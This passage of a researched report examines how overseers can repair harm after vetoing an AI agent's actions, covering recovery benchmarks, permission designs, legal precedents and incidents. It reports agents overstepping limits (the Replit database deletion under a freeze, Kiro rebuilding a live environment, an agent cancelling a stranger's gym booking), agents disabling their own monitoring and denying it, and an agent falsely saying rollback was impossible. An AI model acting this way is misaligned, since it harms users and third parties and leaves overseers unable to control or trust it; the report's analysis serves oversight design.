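The researchers then added three tasks with failures that the instructions didn't mention. In the third, a group booking, the agent had to book flights for three people, and the third booking always failed. The right response was to cancel the first two. They repeated these tasks with a stronger model, which their text calls GPT-5.4 and a note to their table calls GPT-5. Each cell below gives the number of successes in three runs, first with Gemini 2.5 Flash and then with the stronger model:

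| Task | Plain agent | Agent with recovery instructions | SagaLLM | RAC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Machines break down temporarily | 0, then 0 | 3, then 3 | 1, then 1 | 3, then 3 |
| Machines break down for good | 0, then 3 | 0, then 3 | 2, then 0 | 3, then 3 |
| Group booking | 0, then 0 | 0, then 0 | 1, then 0 | 2, then 0 |

Of these tasks, the group booking is the closest to a late veto, because completed steps have to be reversed even though nothing was wrong with them. No set-up handled it reliably. RAC's successes fell from two to none with the stronger model. Perera and colleagues attribute the drop to hallucinations, but three runs per model are too few to tell. If the model made no difference, two successes among six runs would both occur with the same model 40% of the time. More worryingly, RAC averaged 15 compensations per run with Gemini 2.5 Flash, where a single clean reversal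 needs two. Presumably the agent kept booking again after each reversal, which an airline might tolerate but supplier A would not.

SagaLLM's low scores may not reflect the original system, because Perera and colleagues, who built the competing RAC, tested their own reconstruction of it. The published code failed when they ran it, and its authors did not reply to their message. They then added a missing stage, rewrote prompts and repaired errors in the code that the model generated. They published their modified version, so others can check it. They also limited SagaLLM to three rounds of planning. Without that limit, it went through ten rounds on the task with permanent breakdowns, used five million tokens and made 34,000 unnecessary compensations before it stopped. Any system that both replans and compensates on its own needs a limit on how often it does so.

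RAC's results are also inconsistent. For the original Thanksgiving problem, one table lists three successes in three runs and another lists one, apparently with the same model.

### What each system takes for granted

**Every call must pass through the software**, because it can't hold or log an effect that bypasses it. For example, an adapter for the database tool would have missed the request that deleted PocketOS's data, because the agent sent it straight to the hosting company. Cordon does the most to prevent such bypasses. It runs commands in a sandbox without network access by default and sends any permitted traffic through a monitored channel. Atomix and RAC leave that protection to other software.

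**These systems depend on correct labels.** Mohammadi and colleagues put deliberate errors into Atomix's adapters and ran 200 trials of each. When an adapter listed too many resources, transactions waited longer than necessary but no harm resulted. When it listed too few, 66 conflicts got through. A wrong effect class let 17 irreversible effects out, and a missing compensation left 35 effects in place, though Atomix raised an alert in that case. Atomix also relies on the surrounding program to report correctly when earlier work has finished. When the researchers made it report too early, all 200 transactions committed in the wrong order. Cordon similarly needs each tool to declare what it reads, writes and sends.

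SagaLLM and RAC depend most on the third assumption, that compensations work, because they have no other remedy once an effect has been released. If a compensation fails in RAC, the recovery manager reports the error to the user. The report must also list the compensations that have not yet run. Atomix and Cordon need fewer compensations because they hold back more effects.

### Vetoes, faults and older models

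Most of these experiments interrupted the agent with a fault or a change of circumstances:

| Test | Models | What interrupted the task | Was there a veto? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Atomix: customer-service, web and desktop tasks | GPT-4.1, GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4 | Random tool faults | No |
| Atomix: several agents on one order | GPT-4o-mini | Conflicting changes | No |
| Atomix: invalid emails | None named | Five reasons to abort | Yes, in 100 of 500 trials |
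| Cordon: 45 harmful workflows | DeepSeek-V4-Pro | An automatic policy | Yes, when the policy rejected an action |
| Cordon: rollback | None | Scripted mistakes | No |
| SagaLLM: scheduling | Claude 3.7, DeepSeek R1, GPT-4o, o1 | A late flight, a traffic accident | No |
| RAC: customer service and planning | Gemini 2.5 Flash, GPT-5 or GPT-5.4 | Tool failures | No |

Both veto tests placed the veto before the commit. Neither test had a person overturn steps that had already taken effect, give a reason and then judge the repair. The closest evidence on such late vetoes comes from the tests of SagaLLM and RAC, which involve only failures and disruptions.

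All the models are also older than the leading ones of December 2026, such as Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 and OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra. SagaLLM's are the oldest, since Chang and Geng ran their tests in March 2025. The models' age matters little when the safeguard is ordinary code. For example, Atomix will hold an email back whichever model wrote it. Age matters more for comparisons with an unprotected agent. In the task with permanent breakdowns, the unprotected agent went from no successes to three with a stronger model, and RAC's advantage disappeared. Current models may need less help with such failures, though the group booking shows that a stronger model doesn't guarantee a better recovery.

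### Products on sale

Companies that sell backup software now offer rollback for agents. Rubrik announced Agent Rewind in August 2025 and claims that it makes agents' actions "visible, auditable, and reversible" using an audit trail and unalterable snapshots. Riley (2026) reports in *Rubrik turns its platform into an AI agent and ships Agent Cloud* that the company followed with Agent Cloud for Claude in June 2026. Commvault (2026) advertises its AgentRecover as "Recovery from rogue agent actions", and Kovar (2026), in *Commvault Unveils Recovery Studio, Expands AgentRecover For AI Recovery*, reported an expansion of the product in November. These are vendors' claims, and "reversible" can apply only to data that the backup covers. HYCU argues in *AI Resilience Part 5* (2026) that recovery must undo an agent's mistake without erasing legitimate work. HYCU sells recovery software too, but a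 buyer can check whether a product meets this criterion with the kind of test that Waghmare and Sufi ran on edited files.

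## Whether the agent should choose its own remedy

RAC and SagaLLM both let a language model plan part of the recovery, which is reasonable when a machine breaks down or a flight lands late. After a veto, though, the model planning the repair may be the same one whose plan the overseer just rejected. The clinic's manager would have good reason to ask how much of the repair to leave to it.

### Four jobs in a repair

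A repair involves four jobs: choosing the remedy, authorising it, carrying it out and checking the result. The overturned agent could do them, but so could a second model that took no part in the task, the recovery manager or a human operator:

| Job | Overturned agent | Second model | Recovery manager | Human operator |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Choose | Can propose options, but may repeat the misreading that led to the veto | Can rank and criticise options | Can apply a fixed rule, such as restoring cells that nobody else has edited | Knows the reason for the veto or can ask |
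| Authorise | Should not approve its own request | Can refuse a request or refer it to a person | Can enforce permission that a person gave in advance | Can accept losses within their own authority |
| Carry out | Can write messages and respond to replies, if every call goes through the recovery manager | Has the same abilities and needs the same limits | Most reliable for recorded compensations | Needed for negotiation and for anything without a tool |
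| Check | Can point to evidence | Can read long records | Can compare balances, files and orders with the intended result | Decides whether the result is acceptable |

An agent whose action was overturned should never authorise its own remedy, because it could present the rejected plan as a repair and approve it, and the veto would then restrict nothing. A second model is a poor substitute for a person because it can't be held accountable for the clinic's money.

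Carrying out the remedy is less contentious than choosing it. Most remedies in the glove order are single requests with known details, which ordinary code sends more reliably than a model does. The exception is the conversation with supplier A, where somebody has to respond to whatever A offers.

Choosing the remedy is the hard part. The case for leaving that choice to the agent whose action was overturned is that it knows what it did, is fast, and can handle situations that nobody foresaw.

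### Does the agent know what it did?

The purchasing agent's conversation contains the whole task, including why the agent preferred supplier B and what B wrote about the deposit. Probably nobody else has read all of it, and a person starting from an activity log would need time to reconstruct it.

An incident from July 2025 shows that this knowledge has limits. Jason Lemkin, a software entrepreneur, was testing Replit's coding agent under a "code and action freeze", which should have prevented any changes to live systems. Fortune (2025) reported that the agent deleted a live database with records on more than 1,200 executives and over 1,190 companies. The agent wrote that it had run unauthorised commands and "destroyed months of work in seconds". It also told Lemkin that a rollback would not work, claiming, according to his post in the AI Incident Database, that it had destroyed every version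 of the database. Lemkin recovered the data through a rollback anyway.

The agent was right about the deletion but wrong that a rollback was impossible. Whether a rollback exists depends on how Replit built its product, which an agent can't work out from the commands it has run. The Stack quoted what appears to be Replit's documentation, which listed "any database changes" among the things a rollback reverses. Reading that page or trying the rollback was a better test than asking the agent. If the agent had chosen the remedy, it presumably would not have tried a rollback.

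The right answer can also change. Replit has since separated development and production databases, and its rollback no longer affects the production one, so "a rollback will not work" might be correct today. An agent that relies on its training may describe an older version of the product.

Agents also sometimes misreport their own conduct. In October 2026, OpenAI disclosed that agents running on its models had weakened internal safety monitoring during tasks, and that one later denied it, according to ABC News' *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own monitoring* (2026). The company had reported six other incidents in September, all from training or evaluation. They included attempts to conceal mistakes and fabricate data, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *OpenAI reveals six new cases of AI misbehavior, vows transparency*.

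*Documented AI Agent Incidents*, a catalogue kept by the AI evaluation organisation METR, lists 44 cases in which agents clearly acted against their users' intentions, 25 of which involved both overreach and deception. METR collects cases of misconduct, so these figures don't show how often agents misreport ordinary work, though an overseer who has just vetoed a task has some reason to suspect that it was not ordinary.

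Long tasks make the agent's knowledge less dependable even without deception. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes how the company paused access to a long-running model after internal use revealed failures that its tests had missed. OpenAI found that its models were worse at remembering instructions over long runs, and trained the model to remember them better. Summer Yue's agent similarly lost her instruction when its software shortened the conversation.

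Letting a person choose the remedy doesn't help if everything that person knows comes from an agent. Fortune (2026) reported that in March 2026, Amazon attributed one of several problems with its shopping site to "an engineer following inaccurate advice that an agent inferred from an outdated internal wiki". A human was in charge but still acted on the agent's mistake. In its own post, Amazon attributes the size of the problem to systems that let the engineer's error have a broader impact than it should have.

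The agent's account is therefore useful for finding evidence but unreliable as a record of what happened. If the purchasing agent writes that supplier B offered to waive the $300 fee, the recovery manager can look for the message. If no such message exists, the fee stays on the list of losses.

### Is speed an advantage?

A model can draft a repair in seconds, which matters if, say, a confidential file is public and strangers are downloading it. But most of the benefit of that speed comes from containing the damage, and a deployer can authorise one narrow step for that in advance, such as closing the link. Choosing the rest of the remedy is rarely so urgent, and in the glove order the tightest deadline is a day away.

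Where speed does matter, the recovery manager is faster than any model. A second model can also stop the agent quickly without choosing a remedy. The monitor OpenAI added for its long-running model checks the whole course of a task for signs that the model is bypassing a constraint. It can pause the session and alert the user, who decides whether to continue.

An agent's speed also lets it repeat a mistake many times. The rebuilt SagaLLM, for example, made 34,000 unnecessary compensations. A person repairing the same schedule would have noticed the problem much sooner.

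### Can the agent handle what nobody foresaw?

The best argument for letting the agent choose its own remedy is that a language model can read the correspondence and find an option nobody would have written down in advance, such as buying one month from supplier B without the contract if supplier A refuses. A recovery manager can only do what somebody has written down.

An agent that can find the options may still not know which one to choose. In unforeseen cases, each option tends to have a different drawback for someone, and the agent needs to know which drawback the overseer would rather accept. *Human-Guided Harm Recovery for Computer Use Agents* (Li, CH-Wang and colleagues, 2026) provides the most direct evidence on whether a model could learn these preferences.

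### What people want from a repair

Li and colleagues define harm recovery as getting a computer from a harmful state to a safe one by the route that people would prefer. Let τ be a sequence of actions and resulting states, R(τ) a score for how well it matches human preferences, and π a policy for choosing actions. The best policy is then

π* = arg max E[R(τ)], provided that the final state is safe.

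A route must be safe to be acceptable, and preferences determine the choice among the safe routes. The study assumes that something else has already detected the harm. That is a large assumption for an agent working alone, but it holds after a veto because the overseer has already detected the harm.

To find out what R should reward, the researchers had a language model write 775 scenarios in which an agent had caused harm on a computer. Twenty people with programming skills compared pairs of repair plans and explained what they liked and disliked. The researchers drew eight criteria from the 40 responses.

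A further 230 people then rated pairs of plans from 1 to 5 on each criterion and picked the plan they would want the agent to carry out. This produced 1,130 paired judgements. A regression estimated how much one extra point on a criterion changed the odds of a plan being picked, with the other ratings held equal:

| Criterion | What a high rating means | Change in the odds per point |
|---|---|---|
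| Speed | The agent can finish the plan quickly | +29% |
| Focus | The plan targets the core problem without overreach | +28% |
| Comprehensiveness | The plan addresses every aspect and every harm | −27% |
| Likelihood of success | The plan will probably work as intended | No clear effect |
| Long-term resolution | The harm will not recur | No clear effect |
| Side harms | The repair causes no new harm | No clear effect |
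| Communication | The people affected learn what happened | No clear effect |
| Autonomy | The plan respects users' choices and consults them | No clear effect |

People preferred fast, targeted repairs and marked plans down for thoroughness. They may still care whether a plan works. A plan that looks thorough probably also looks likely to succeed, and a regression can't easily separate the effects of two ratings that rise and fall together.

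The weights also varied by scenario. Communication and autonomy counted for more in those about mental-health support or access to accounts, and speed counted for more in one about routing city traffic. A clinic that told its agent always to prefer the quickest repair would be relying on an average that may not fit its situation.

### Why the raters disagreed

Two people rated each of 130 pairs, so the researchers could measure how far they agreed. They used Cohen's kappa, which compares the observed rate of agreement, p_o, with the rate expected from chance, p_e:

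κ = (p_o − p_e) / (1 − p_e)

Li and colleagues found a kappa of only 0.15, where 0 means that two people agree no more often than they would by chance. If raters picked each of the two plans about half the time, two people would want the same plan in 57.5% of cases, compared with 50% by chance. With only 130 pairs, the true rate could plausibly be from 49% to 66%.

The researchers attribute the disagreement to values, with some people caring more about speed and others about thoroughness or being consulted. That is plausible, but some of the disagreement comes from the design, because the researchers told the model that wrote the scenarios to produce situations with "no single clear best way to fix" them. Some may also be noise, since the raters were judging unfamiliar technical incidents. Asking the same people to judge the same pairs twice would help separate values from noise.

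Whatever its source, the disagreement limits what any model can learn from such data. Suppose a share q of people prefers one plan and the rest prefer the other. Two people drawn at random agree with probability q² + (1 − q)², which equals 0.575 when q is about 0.69. So even a program that always picked the more popular plan would match a given person's choice only about 69% of the time, and roughly three overseers in ten would get a plan they liked less. If q varied between pairs of plans, the program still couldn't do better on average.

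In scenarios like these, there may be no single correct remedy that an agent could be trained to find, and the practical answer is to ask the overseer concerned. An overseer could also state preferences beforehand, for example that keeping the clinic supplied is worth up to $500. Li and colleagues likewise suggest that future work could tailor recovery to individual users.

Even when agreement about plans is low, some parts of a repair are matters of fact. A program can check whether supplier B returned $5,700 and whether the colleague's spreadsheet edits survived. A deployer can make such outcomes fixed requirements and let the overseer choose among the remedies that meet them.

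### BackBench

Li and colleagues also tested whether their preference data could improve actual repairs. Their benchmark, BackBench, has 50 tasks on a simulated desktop computer. Each starts just after an agent has supposedly done damage, which may involve lost access, financial harm, corrupted data, deliberate misuse or security problems. The agent has either 15 or 50 steps to repair it.

In one task, an agent posted a spreadsheet of sensitive employee information in a company-wide chat channel instead of the accounting team's private one. One repair was to delete the message, check who could still open the file, share it in the right channel and tell the people concerned.

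Claude Sonnet 4.5 carried out the repairs in all three set-ups:

- The *base agent* started work without a separate plan.
- In the *rubric* version, Sonnet 4.5 first wrote ten plans, and GPT-4.1 picked one using the eight criteria.
- In the *preference-trained* version, a much smaller model trained on the 1,130 judgements picked from ten plans.

Thirty people watched pairs of videos showing the repairs and chose the better repair in each pair. The researchers converted these choices into ratings like those used in chess, where a lead of d points means people prefer the higher-rated system with probability 1 / (1 + 10^(−d/400)). The preference-trained version finished 120 points ahead of the base agent, which corresponds to people preferring it 67% of the time. The rubric version finished 75 points ahead, which corresponds to 61%.

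These gains are sizeable, but they may not all come from the preference data. The base agent had no written plan, and no set-up followed a plan picked at random from the ten, so part of the improvement may come from planning before acting. The gains were largest with the 15-step limit, where a wasted step matters most, which also fits that explanation. The ratings also measure only which of two repairs people preferred, not how many of the 50 harms any system repaired.

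A model that helped choose a repair may be biased when it judges the result. In the study, GPT-4.1 also judged summaries of the same repairs. Like the human judges, it ranked the base agent last, but it reversed the order of the other two systems and put the rubric version, whose plans it had picked, first. It preferred the rubric version to the base agent 75% of the time, compared with 61% for people. The gap between the top two systems could be due to chance, and bias is only one possible explanation, but a deployer can easily avoid the risk by having a different model check the result.

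BackBench says little about how an agent repairs its own mistake. The researchers staged the damage, so the agent had not misread anyone's request and had no earlier reasoning to defend. BackBench's division of labour does carry over to a late veto. One model would draft several plans, another would rank them, and the overseer could then choose from the best few.

### A remedy needs its own permission

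The agents in BackBench had the computer's administrator password and were invited to use it. The planning instructions ruled out sending emails, but the agents could change almost anything on the computer. An agent in a real organisation should not have that much freedom, because a remedy can do as much damage as the action it is meant to cancel.

Agent libOS, which prevents a restored agent from regaining revoked permissions, does not yet compensate for outside effects. Zhang writes that a future compensation feature would have to be a new protected operation with its own authority, check on where information may flow, and audit record. An agent with permission to pay a deposit would therefore need separate permission to claim it back.

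The underlying rule is a conjunction. A process p may carry out a request r only if

live(p) ∧ cap(p, r) ∧ ceiling(p, r) ∧ approved(p, r) ∧ budget(p, r) ∧ primitive(r).

A request goes ahead only if it meets every condition. The process making the request must be running and must hold a *capability*, which is a specific right over a specific resource. The request must stay within the limits of the current task, fit the budget, and go through one of the software's controlled operations, and a policy or a person must have approved it. If the manager approves a refund claim but the agent has no right to use the refund system, the claim doesn't go ahead.

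Zhang adds that records never grant authority. A log entry showing that the manager approved the $6,000 deposit helps explain the payment, but an agent can't use it as permission to reverse the payment. In tests on 33 tasks, the software blocked every unauthorised effect and no permitted ones. The tests covered ordinary actions, not compensations.

This seems to conflict with the rule in *A Five-Plane Reference Architecture* that permission for an action can extend to its compensation. The two are compatible if the advance permission is specific. When the manager approves the deposit, she could use the same form to give the agent a separate right to claim up to $6,000 back from supplier B into the clinic's account. A general right to "undo the purchase" would leave the agent to decide what that includes.

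Specific permission matters because undoing an action often takes wider access than doing it:

| Original action | Access it used | Possible remedy | Access the remedy needs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Edit the glove row | Write to one row | Restore the old copy of the sheet | Write to every row |
| Cancel the order with supplier A | Cancel an order | Reinstate the order | Place orders, and so spend money |
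| Pay the deposit | Pay supplier B | Claim the refund | Submit a claim in the clinic's name |
| Email 40 members of staff | Send from the clinic's address | Delete the message from their inboxes | Administrator access to 40 mailboxes |

The last row is the most worrying because any program can send an email, but removing it afterwards requires the power to open and delete other people's mail. An agent given this power to clean up its mistakes would be far more dangerous than one that could only send messages. A correction email is therefore the better remedy, even though it leaves more residue.

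An agent with recovery access should not be able to destroy what later repairs depend on, such as PocketOS's backups. Wang and colleagues describe a user who wanted to clear a single project's cache. Google's Antigravity agent instead deleted an entire drive partition with a command that bypasses the recycle bin, and attempts to recover the files largely failed.

### Inherited authority and the Kiro outage

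An outage at Amazon in December 2025 shows how an agent can end up with more authority than anyone meant to give it. Wang and colleagues, who rely on press reports, write that Amazon's coding agent, Kiro, was fixing a bug for an engineer at AWS, the company's cloud business, and inherited the engineer's elevated access. That access let Kiro bypass the rule that two people must approve changes to live systems. It chose to delete and rebuild the environment, and a service in mainland China was offline for about 13 hours.

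Amazon disputes the interpretation. It attributes the interruption to user error, "specifically misconfigured access controls", and argues that any developer tool or manual action could have caused the same problem. It says the interruption was brief, affected one service, a tool for tracking cloud costs, in one of 39 regions, and drew no customer enquiries. It also rejects the Financial Times' claim of a second such event.

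According to The Decoder, the Financial Times reported that AWS treated its AI tools as an extension of the person using them, so the tools had the same permissions and didn't need a second approval. Amazon replied that the engineer had "broader permissions than expected" and that Kiro asks for authorisation by default.

The two sides disagree about whether to blame the AI, but by both accounts the access was too broad. Amazon has since made peer review mandatory for access to live systems, which is sensible whichever side is right. Amazon is right that a person could have made the same mistake, but that doesn't settle who should have approved the deletion, because a second approval is meant to catch one person's mistake, whatever tool that person uses.

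An agent that requests a remedy through someone's account may also register that person's approval without their knowledge. Suppose the clinic requires both the manager and the finance officer to approve any new standing order. If the agent works through the manager's account, its request to reinstate supplier A's order may count as the manager's signature. The finance officer would then believe the manager had agreed, though the manager may not have seen the request.

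The recovery manager should therefore act under its own identity, with rights that apply only to the remedies a person has approved. Deleting and rebuilding is a tempting way to repair software because it often works, but it affects far more of the system than most of the faults it fixes. With rights limited in this way, Kiro could have proposed deleting and rebuilding but would have needed a second person's agreement before carrying it out.

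### Developers' rules for their models

Developers also try to train restraint into the models. In its Model Spec, a public description of how its models should behave, OpenAI tells them to work within an agreed scope and limit side effects, especially ones that are hard to reverse. It also encourages them to make changes easier to undo, for example by backing up a file first.

Anthropic's constitution for its Claude models, published in January 2026, asks them not to undermine people's ability to correct them or shut them down, although they may object openly. It also says that pausing for confirmation is most likely to be worth the delay just before a potentially destructive action.

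*Microsoft Drafts AI Code of Conduct, Emphasizes Human Control* (THE Journal, September 2026) describes a draft code in which Microsoft ranks human control above finishing a task. The draft requires models to accept shutdown, and to fail a task if the only alternative is to work around a rule. Microsoft had not yet used the draft in training when it published the document.

These rules would help the clinic mostly before and during the veto. An agent that followed them would have kept a copy of the spreadsheet, asked before cancelling the order with supplier A, and stopped when the manager objected. They help less after the veto, because an agent can be willing to stop and still not know whether to claim the deposit back. Microsoft's rule about failing a task comes closest to addressing this. An agent without permission to claim the refund should report that and wait, even if it could get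 the money back through the manager's account.

Rules like these also influence a model without binding it. Wang and colleagues describe a prohibition typed into a prompt as a request that the agent weighs against others, and OpenAI's disclosures suggest that training doesn't reliably turn such requests into firm limits. If the clinic wants to be certain that its agent can't reinstate an order alone, the ordering system has to block the agent from doing so.

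## Operators, affected people and outside rules

The clinic's manager can choose to give up the clinic's own $300. A remedy that takes money or a place in a queue from someone else is harder to justify, but after some late vetoes every possible remedy does this. An incident at an Australian gym was close to such a case.

### The gym waiting list

A man named Andrew used an OpenClaw agent, running on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, to book popular gym classes. The AI Incident Database's *Incident 1642* dates the case to 30 April 2026. Andrew was fourth on the waiting list for a class and asked whether the agent could move him to the top. According to The Next Web's *An AI agent deleted a stranger from a gym waitlist*, the agent replied that it had already cancelled the first person's booking as a test, so Andrew was now third.

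Andrew told the agent to undo the cancellation, but it couldn't. The gym's software checked whether a user had permission to book or join a list for someone else, but not whether they had permission to cancel. The agent could therefore remove a stranger from the list but not put them back. The stranger could rejoin, but only at the end of the list.

Accounts differ on whether the removal came before or after Andrew's request. Axios' *Tenacious AI agents expose dark side of machine autonomy* (2026) places it after, while The Next Web, citing the Australian broadcaster ABC, places it before. The order affects how much blame Andrew deserves, since asking to jump a queue risks harming others in it, but the stranger lost the place either way.

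Wang and colleagues use the case to illustrate that, in their incidents, the person who delegates a task, the person it harms and the person who has to repair the harm are often different people. Here Andrew delegated the task, the stranger lost a place, and only the gym or its software supplier could restore it. Andrew had the agent report the flaw to the supplier but, according to The Next Web, nobody appears to have told the stranger. In an August notice about the case, the Australian Signals Directorate (ASD, 2026), the government's cyber-security agency, advised users to give agents only low-risk tasks and advised online services to fix their security, but gave no advice on informing or compensating the person who was removed.

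The right remedy depends on what has happened to the list since. Suppose the stranger, two other members and Andrew were waiting, in that order:

| What has happened since | Possible remedy | Who loses |
|---|---|---|
| No place has opened | Put the stranger back in first position | Nobody loses anything they were entitled to |
| One place has opened, and the second member has taken it | Give the stranger the next place | The stranger, if no other place opens before the class |
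| One place has opened, and the second member has taken it | Take that place back for the stranger | A member who did nothing wrong and may have made plans |
| One place has opened, and the second member has taken it | Add a place to the class | The gym, if it has the room |

The first remedy is an ordinary correction. The others determine who bears a loss, and that decision belongs to the gym, not Andrew. But the gym has a stake in the outcome because its own booking system let the agent in.

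### Mistaken trades on stock exchanges

Stock exchanges have long dealt with this problem. When an exchange cancels a mistaken sale, the buyer loses whatever the sale was worth to them, so exchanges have written rules about which trades they will cancel.

The best-known test of these rules came on 1 August 2012, when faulty software at the US broker Knight Capital turned 212 customer orders into more than 4 million trades in 45 minutes. *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013), an order by the US Securities and Exchange Commission, traces the fault to a technician who failed to copy new code to one of eight servers. An obsolete program on that server kept sending orders to the market after the customers' orders were complete. Knight ended up holding about $3.5 billion of unwanted shares in 80 companies and owing about $3.15 billion of shares in 74 others. It lost more than $460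 million on these positions.

Nearly all the trades from Knight Capital's 2012 malfunction stood, although nobody doubted that they were a mistake. The New York Stock Exchange reviewed trading in 140 stocks and cancelled trades in six. KALW's *Sharp Swings In Stocks Renew Concerns About Computer Trading* (2012) quotes the exchange's notice, which cancelled trades in those six made between 9:30 and 10:15 a.m. at prices at least 30% above or below the day's opening price. Mondo Visione's *Knight Capital Trading Malfunction Spooks Trading On New York Stock Exchange* (2012) lists the cut-offs for each stock. For the stock WZE, the exchange cancelled trades at $4.68 or more, which implies an opening price of $3.60, so anyone who had sold at $4.67 kept the money.

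A similar test remains in force. The Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), which supervises US brokers, applies it to trades that take place outside the exchanges. Under FINRA's *11892. Clearly Erroneous Transactions in Exchange-Listed Securities*, a trade that is open to review is clearly erroneous if

|p − r| / r ≥ θ

Here p is the price of the trade, r is a reference price (usually the last sale before it), and θ is a threshold. The main thresholds for normal trading hours are:

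| Size of the event | Reference price | θ |
|---|---|---|
| Fewer than 5 stocks | Up to $25 | 10% |
| Fewer than 5 stocks | Over $25, up to $50 | 5% |
| Fewer than 5 stocks | Over $50 | 3% |
| 5 to 19 stocks within five minutes | Any | 10% |
| 20 or more stocks within five minutes | Any | 30% |

Suppose a stock last sold at $20 and a faulty program then buys it at $24, 20% more. If the fault affects only that stock, FINRA can cancel the trade because it exceeds the 10% threshold, but if the fault affects 20 stocks, the same trade stands. The bigger malfunction gets less relief because immediate finality may be necessary to keep a market orderly when so many trades are in doubt. Some of the buyers and sellers will already have traded again in reliance on the first trade, which is the problem of cascading rollback on a much larger scale.

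A FINRA officer, who is not a party to the trade, generally rules on it within 30 minutes of learning of it, and no later than the start of trading the next day. In an event involving five or more stocks, the officer can't consider extra factors, such as a system malfunction. FINRA then notifies both sides, and the losing side can usually appeal, but not if FINRA made the ruling jointly with other self-regulators. Exchanges set similar limits for their members. MIAX's *Clearly Erroneous Error Review or Appeal* (2023), a form for one exchange, allows 30 minutes from the trade to request a review and 30 minutes from the ruling to appeal. It also lets the member ask for an adjustment instead of a cancellation, so forward completion is an option here too.

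Regulators have since tried to reduce the need for cancellations. US markets now have price bands that block most extreme trades, so FINRA excludes most trades in normal hours from review. An exchange proposed a comparable limit in a filing that Justia (2022) reproduces. FINRA still reviews trades outside the bands if a broker's technical fault caused them. A broker that requests such a review must certify that the fault was genuine.

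Knight wanted more of its trades cancelled, according to a Wall Street Journal report cited in *Please Tell the Regulators* (2012), a post by Better Markets, which campaigns for financial regulation. The SEC refused to go beyond the rules. Its chairman, Mary Schapiro, later said there was "not a good reason to socialize the losses", according to Financial Planning's *Schapiro*. Knight's shareholders lost 70% of their equity, and other firms had to rescue the company.

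That argument is persuasive for Knight's own loss, but leaving the trades in place did not protect everyone else. The SEC found that Knight's orders moved prices by more than 10% in 37 stocks. Some other investors therefore paid more or received less than they otherwise would have, while others gained. Because the trades stood, the exchange did not have to decide who deserved what, but an investor who had bought at a price 20% too high because of Knight was held to that price.

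The rule's main virtue was that it had been set in advance. After the "flash crash" of 6 May 2010, exchange officials worked out a standard as the markets closed. They cancelled trades at prices 60% away from the last price before the crash, in 286 securities, according to the SEC. Anyone who had bought shares cheaply that afternoon could not know whether the purchase would stand. By 2012 the threshold was already public, so nobody could draft it to suit Knight or the traders on the other side. In a statement summarised in CMS's *SEC* (2012), Schapiro credited the clear rules with giving the market certainty.

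An AI agent's action seldom has anything like a reference price. No market figure shows how wrong it was to cancel the standing order with supplier A, for example. The gym's waiting list is closer to the exchange's situation because the system recorded who was first. A gym could easily publish a rule for restoring places before it needs one.

### Disputed payments

In the United States, Regulation E sets the procedure for errors in debit-card payments and other electronic transfers from consumers' accounts. The customer starts the process by notifying the bank within 60 days of when the bank sends the first statement showing the error. The bank then has ten business days to investigate, or up to 45 days (90 in some cases) if it returns the money provisionally in the meantime. If it finds no error, it may take the provisional credit back.

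Provisional credit is a useful idea for late vetoes generally because it can be undone. The bank can give the customer the money during a long investigation, before it has settled the dispute. The gym could similarly keep the next free place empty until it had worked out who should get it.

Unwanted payments are usually judged by whether the customer authorised the transfer, a test that fits AI agents badly. Under Regulation E, a transfer is generally not unauthorised if the customer gave the card or login details to the person who made it. According to the official commentary, a customer who lends a card to a relative or co-worker is fully liable even if that person spends more than agreed, until the customer tells the bank that the person may no longer make transfers. It is unsettled whether the same reasoning applies to software, which is not a person. If it does, a customer who vetoes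 a purchase only by telling the agent to stop will pay for that purchase and any others the agent makes before the customer notifies the bank.

Regulation Z also lets a consumer dispute a credit card charge for goods that they did not accept or that the seller did not deliver as agreed. Card networks run their own procedure, the *chargeback*, in which the customer's bank reclaims the money from the seller's bank and the seller can contest this with evidence. If the customer wins, the seller usually bears the loss. That is fair if the seller sent the wrong goods, but much less fair if it sent what the agent ordered.

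These consumer rules would not help the clinic recover its deposit, because Regulation E covers only accounts for personal, family or household purposes. The clinic depends on the refund terms it agreed with supplier B.

Payment schemes for agents have so far focused on evidence. In the Agent Payments Protocol, which Google introduced in September 2025, customers sign digital records called mandates. They approve the exact basket if they are present, or sign instructions with limits, such as a maximum price, if the agent shops alone. If a customer later disputes a purchase, the bank can compare it with what the customer signed.

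If the clinic had signed an instruction allowing a deposit of up to $5,000, the record would show that the agent exceeded its authority by paying $6,000. If the limit was $6,000, the record would instead help supplier B by proving that the clinic had authorised the payment an hour before the manager vetoed the switch. Mandates therefore help settle whether the agent disobeyed, but an overseer who vetoes an action late may have no disobedience to complain about.

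Other schemes leave disputes largely to the shop. The Agentic Commerce Protocol, published by OpenAI and Stripe in 2025, and Google's Universal Commerce Protocol, announced in January 2026, both keep the shop as the official seller. Customers take return and refund requests to the shop, as with any other online purchase. Both protocols are technical specifications, so neither gives buyers a new legal right to cancel a purchase after changing their minds about an agent's choice.

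### Contracts made by software

If supplier B disputed the clinic's right to withdraw, contract law would probably decide the outcome. The Uniform Electronic Transactions Act of 1999, which every US state except New York has adopted in some form, allows two computer programs to make a binding contract even if no person reviewed what they did. The manager therefore couldn't escape a contract just because only the agent had seen it.

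Section 10 of the Act allows some people to withdraw from a mistake. It applies when an individual makes an error while dealing with another party's automated system and the system gave no opportunity to prevent or correct it. The individual must

1. promptly tell the other party, on learning of the error, that they did not intend to be bound;
2. take reasonable steps to return whatever they received, or destroy it if the other party asks them to; and
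3. not have used it or benefited from it.

The parties can't remove this right by agreement. But it only protects people dealing with someone else's software, so it doesn't help someone whose own software made the mistake. For example, if a sales clerk at supplier B types $0.70 a box instead of $7 into a form run by the clinic's agent, and the form has no confirmation step, the clerk's employer has a good argument for withdrawing, provided that it acts promptly. If the clinic's agent made the same mistake, section 10 would leave the matter to the ordinary law of mistake and the terms of the contract. A business that deploys an agent therefore has a reason to build in a confirmation step for the people who deal with it.

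The Act also covers errors in transmission between parties who have agreed on a security procedure. A party that followed the procedure can avoid the effect of the error if the other party didn't follow it and would have caught the error by doing so. This may be the more useful rule for two companies whose agents trade with each other regularly.

The UN's trade-law commission, UNCITRAL, addressed mistakes by a party's own system in its 2024 Model Law on Automated Contracting. The model law attributes a system's actions to a party, normally the one that uses the system. However, the other party can't rely on an action if the party that used the system could not reasonably have expected it and the other party knew, or should have known, that it was unexpected.

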